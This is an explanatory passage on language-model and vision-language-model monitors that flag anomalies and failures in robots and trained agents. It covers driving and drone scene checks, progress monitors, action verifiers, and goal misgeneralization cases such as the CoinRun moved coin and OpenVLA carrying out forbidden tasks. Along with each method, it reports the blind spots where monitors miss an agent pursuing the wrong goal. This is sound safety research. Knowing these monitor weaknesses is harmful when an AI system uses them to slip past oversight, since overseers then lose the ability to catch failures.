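A developer who can predict which goals an agent might have learned still has to specify which one the designer wanted, and the simplest way is to write it down. Since 2023, robotics researchers have built monitors from language models and from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The monitor receives a description of the task and assesses whether anything in the scene could interfere with the task.

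A written objective removes the obstacle that two designers with identical training data posed for ordinary detectors. The score now depends on the input $x$, the training data $D$ and the objective $g$:

$$s(x,D,g)$$

Suppose the coin is on square 2 of the corridor, the wall is on square 4, and the agent goes to the wall. One designer has written "reach the coin" and the other "reach the wall". A monitor that is told the objective can raise an alarm for the first designer but not the second, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate no longer have to add up to 1. But it will do so only if it detects where the coin is, correctly predicts what the agent will do, and interprets the objective as the designer does.

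### From a camera image to a fallback plan

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes an early monitor of this kind, built after reports of odd failures in Tesla cars. One car had reacted to traffic lights that a truck was carrying, and others had braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The researchers call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of ordinary things. They differ from semantic shift because they don't require a new class. A coin halfway along a CoinRun level would fit the definition.

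Their driving monitor worked in three steps, and a later system added a fourth:

1. **Scene description.** Twice a second, an object detector compares the camera image with a list of phrases that pair objects with places, such as "near the road". It outputs a list of what it finds.
2. **Prompt.** A template tells a language model to look for anything that could make the car act unsafely, unpredictably or against traffic rules. It includes a worked example, in which the car might mistake a pedestrian's green balloon for a green light.
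3. **Judgement.** For each object, the model answers four questions, such as whether the object is common on roads and whether it could influence the car. It labels each object normal or anomalous, then does the same for the whole scene.
4. **Fallback.** In Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, the model also chooses between continuing and a few prepared manoeuvres, such as landing a drone at another site.

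The 2023 study tested the driving monitor in a simulator on 50 anomalies and 1,585 ordinary observations. The monitor caught 92% of the anomalies and flagged 22% of the ordinary observations. At two checks a second, that averages one false alarm every 2.3 seconds.

The hit rate is also generous, because one alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view counted as a hit. Random alarms on 22% of checks would catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. Luck probably doesn't explain the result, though, because in the episodes with anomalies, Mahalanobis distance flagged 37% of ordinary observations and caught 48% of the anomalies, while the language model flagged 12% and caught 92%.

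Most of the monitor's mistakes came from the scene descriptions. For example, the object detector sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. But the language model caught only 9% of the errors made by the car's own object detector, compared with 80% for a method that measures the detector's uncertainty, at similar false-alarm rates.

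These experiments used a language model that is several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested several newer models on real driving cases, but its findings are qualitative.

### Fast checks and slow reasoning

A model that reasons in writing can be too slow for a moving robot. GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reply in the 2024 drone tests. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that the time spent on a diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor was meant to prevent.

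Sinha and colleagues therefore put a fast novelty check in front of the slow model. A small language model turns each scene description into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The check compares this embedding with those from ordinary operation and flags the scene if none are similar. Finding the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds. Once a scene is flagged, the drone follows a path that keeps every fallback within reach until the slow model produces its answer. In 500 simulated scenarios, this planner always reached the fallback that the slow model chose, while a planner that did not account for the delay did so in 23%.

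To test the slow stage, the researchers wrote descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi. Some were dangerous, such as a fighter jet nearby, and others were harmless, such as a plane on a known flight path. GPT-4 caught 89% of the dangerous scenes and flagged 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step. When it had to answer at once, the rates were 65% and 6%. In a flight with a real drone, an unfamiliar but harmless keyboard on the ground set off the fast check, and the slow model correctly let the drone land.

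But the slow model decides whether a novelty matters, and a hazard that the fast check misses never reaches it. A description that lists a coin, a wall and a monster would be the same wherever the coin was, so the fast check would pass a moved coin as familiar, however well the slow model understood the task.

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) moved the slow reasoning to before the emergency. A language model lists ways the robot could fail, such as "Near Human". During operation, the system flags a place if its description is closer to one of these failures than nearly all descriptions of safe places are. It could distinguish a ladder from a person on a ladder, although each object is safe by itself.

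The team compared this method with prompting a model on the spot, using descriptions that a four-legged robot had collected in a room under construction:

| Method | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten listed failures, Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 2% |
| Ten listed failures, OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 18% |
| Prompted GPT-4o | 89% | 60% |
| Prompted o3-mini | 95% | 20% |
| Prompted o4-mini | 100% | 30% |

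Performance depended heavily on the embedding model. Of the three compared, Qwen2 was the best here but the worst on made-up scenes for boats and cars. The method also requires a person or model to list the right failure in advance. For CoinRun, the list would need an entry such as "coin away from the end of the level".

### Watching whether the task makes progress

A monitor can also judge the robot's behaviour instead of the scene alone. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, gave a vision-language model a description of the task, a video of the robot so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asked it whether the robot was failing. A second detector, running in parallel, checked whether the robot's successive plans were consistent with each other.

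The two detectors suit different failures. A robot that switches between plans is likely to trigger the consistency check, but one that follows a single plan and puts an object in the wrong place may not. In tests where most of the behaviour was consistent but unsuccessful, the consistency check alone caught only 44% of failures, and adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%. When a real robot had to push a chair, the vision-language model caught nine of ten failures and raised no false alarms in ten successful runs.

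Detecting novelty alone can work badly, as one of the simulated tasks, closing a box, shows. When the researchers changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors based on embedding similarity flagged all of those successes. GPT-4o flagged only 5% of them when given video, but all of them when given a single image.

A single image often cannot show what has happened. In *VLM-DEWM* (2026), when a robot dropped an object on the way, vision-language models without memory consistently took the empty gripper to mean that the robot had placed the object successfully. Similarly, a single CoinRun frame of the agent at the end wall would not show whether it had run past a coin.

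*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) replaces the outside model with a small model trained on the policy's activations, which takes less compute. But if the policy has learned the wrong goal, relying on the small model has the same weakness as relying on the CoinRun critic's estimates.

The wording of a prompt also acts as a kind of threshold for raising an alarm. For a robot arm, Elhafsi and colleagues told the model to flag any similar-looking object "just in case", while *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) uses a supervisor prompt with the instruction to stay silent when in doubt. Neither phrase corresponds to a known false-alarm rate, so a developer has to measure the rate on familiar runs. Even listing the same objects in a different order reversed the verdict in two of the driving examples.

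### What the scene leaves out

Even a monitor that understands the task may be unable to predict how a particular policy will fail. In the 2023 study, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls. The researchers added either an unrelated object or a lookalike, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple. The language model flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the unrelated objects, which broadly matched human judgement.

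Yet the alarms hardly predicted failure. In the 500 episodes with an added object, the monitor flagged 52% of the arm's failures and 50% of its successes. An autoencoder with no description of the task did slightly better, flagging 41% of failures and 34% of successes. The arm often failed for no obvious reason. For instance, it would repeatedly reach for an empty part of the table. Elhafsi and colleagues conclude that such a monitor needs information about the abilities and weaknesses of the system it supervises.

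The same problem would arise with the moved coin. Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent missed about 41% of moved coins, so if a monitor flagged every level with a moved coin, about 59% of its alarms would be false. For an agent that had learned to fetch coins, nearly all the alarms would be false, but a monitor whose only input is the scene could not distinguish the two agents.

Knowing the agent's planned action would help the monitor. If the coin is on square 2 of the corridor and the agent plans to go to square 4, the plan conflicts with "reach the coin", whatever correlation the agent learned in training. In CoinRun, the monitor would often learn little from the next move alone, because an agent heading for the coin and one heading for the wall would both run right until they neared the coin. The monitor would need to see a plan that extended past the coin.

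In *FPC-VLA* (2025), a vision-language model receives the task and the gripper's proposed movement, then approves the movement or suggests a correction. *HELM* (2026) trains a small network that uses the scene, the proposed action, the current subgoal and a record of earlier steps to predict whether the robot will fail within five steps. The record matters because an action that looks sensible can be wrong if the robot has already done it. Many robot policies plan several moves at once, and *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) judges how much of a proposed sequence a robot can carry out without losing the ability to complete its task.

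How much the planned action adds is less clear. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained one detector on camera images and another that also used the planned actions to predict what would happen next. Both learned from runs labelled as successes or failures, with no written objective. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone:

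| Robot policy | Scene only | Scene and planned actions | Alarm from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| π0 | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.865 |
| π0.5 | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.785 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.752 | 0.761 | 0.779 |

The two detectors were about equally accurate. For OpenVLA, accuracy dropped to 0.603 when the researchers retrained the second detector with its action input set to zero. That drop exaggerates the value of actions, because the scene-only detector reached 0.744 without them. Using both detectors raised alarms earlier than using the scene-only detector alone in all four settings. Planned actions might matter more when a robot skilfully pursues the wrong goal, since the scene can look normal until the robot has finished, but *ReAP* does not separate these failures from others.

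### A robot that carries out the wrong task

Vision-language-action models such as OpenVLA turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Several recent failure detectors for these models use signals from the model itself. *SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from the model's internal features, and *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the Mahalanobis distance of those features with a check on whether successive plans agree. A robot that steadily carries out a familiar but unwanted task could pass both detectors.

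Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) studied this case in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* by giving OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove" in a simulated kitchen scene where it had learned ten tasks. OpenVLA carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. A detector based on the entropy of its actions flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs.

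Their own monitor compares what the robot seems to be doing with what the instruction allows. A probe reads OpenVLA's internal activations $h_t$ at time $t$ and gives a probability to each of the ten goals and to stalling. With $A$ as the set of allowed outcomes, the score is

$$s_t=\max_{k\notin A}\log p(k\mid h_t)-\max_{k\in A}\log p(k\mid h_t)$$

If the most likely forbidden outcome has a probability of 0.7 and the most likely allowed one has a probability of 0.2, the score is log(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. The monitor raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for ten steps.

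When the researchers changed the instruction halfway through a run, the monitor flagged 88% of the runs in which the robot failed to follow the new instruction and 13% of those in which it succeeded. Action entropy flagged 39% of the failures. Most of the failures ended in a stall. On the 17 scored runs in which the robot completed a wrong task, the monitor's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.67 for entropy. A version that used only camera images and the words of the instruction performed about as well, so a monitor may not need access to the policy's internals.

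The monitor failed on instructions that prohibited a task. It flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did the forbidden task, but also all 25 in which the robot stalled and so obeyed the instruction. Its probe mostly detected which task the instruction named, so the monitor did no better than a rule that raises an alarm whenever the instruction contains the word "not". Both versions of the monitor also learned from labelled runs of ten known tasks, and a developer may not have a list of known tasks for a new environment.

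Like the agent in the moved-coin example, the robot kept its skill but used it for the wrong goal. Here, though, the researchers changed the instruction and left the objects where they were. In a smaller test, they gave instructions that combined familiar objects and places in new ways, and OpenVLA performed a similar training task instead in 5 of 24 runs. In one run, it put the bowl on the stove when the instruction named the cream cheese. This test is closer to a broken correlation, but their main monitor results cover only prohibitions and changed instructions.

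### Applying a stated objective to the coin

Trinh and colleagues doubt that the agent's representation contains the coin. A monitor with its own view of the screen would not depend on whether it does, but it would still have to find the coin and report its position, and the coin is small and may be off the screen for part of the level. Vision-language models can miss details that matter to a task. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), people could see at once that a gripper had released an object too far above a surface, a mistake that is hard to detect from camera images alone.

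The wording of the objective could also mislead the monitor. "Finish the level" is a natural description of the objective in CoinRun, but a model could take it to mean reaching the end wall. In the driving tests, the language model similarly accepted a stop sign on a billboard because a car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs".

The closest test involving a moved goal used the maze game, where the cheese was always near the top right corner in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) told GPT-4 that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese, showed it runs from training and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the runs could not distinguish the cheese from its location. In the example they print, however, it listed a change in the cheese's location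 as one of eight possible problems, along with larger mazes and fake cheeses. A monitor that raised an alarm for every item on that list might flag many changes that the agent could handle.

GPT-4 was also fairly good at checking finished runs. In a set of 100 runs, half of them successful, it correctly judged whether the mouse had reached the cheese in 77, although it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself. The mazes were grids of numbers with the cheese marked as 10, so GPT-4 did not have to find the cheese in a picture. Nait El Barj and Sautory used GPT-4's preferences to retrain the agent, not to raise alarms during deployment.

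No one appears to have published a test of a monitor with a stated objective on CoinRun with the coin moved, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate there are unknown.
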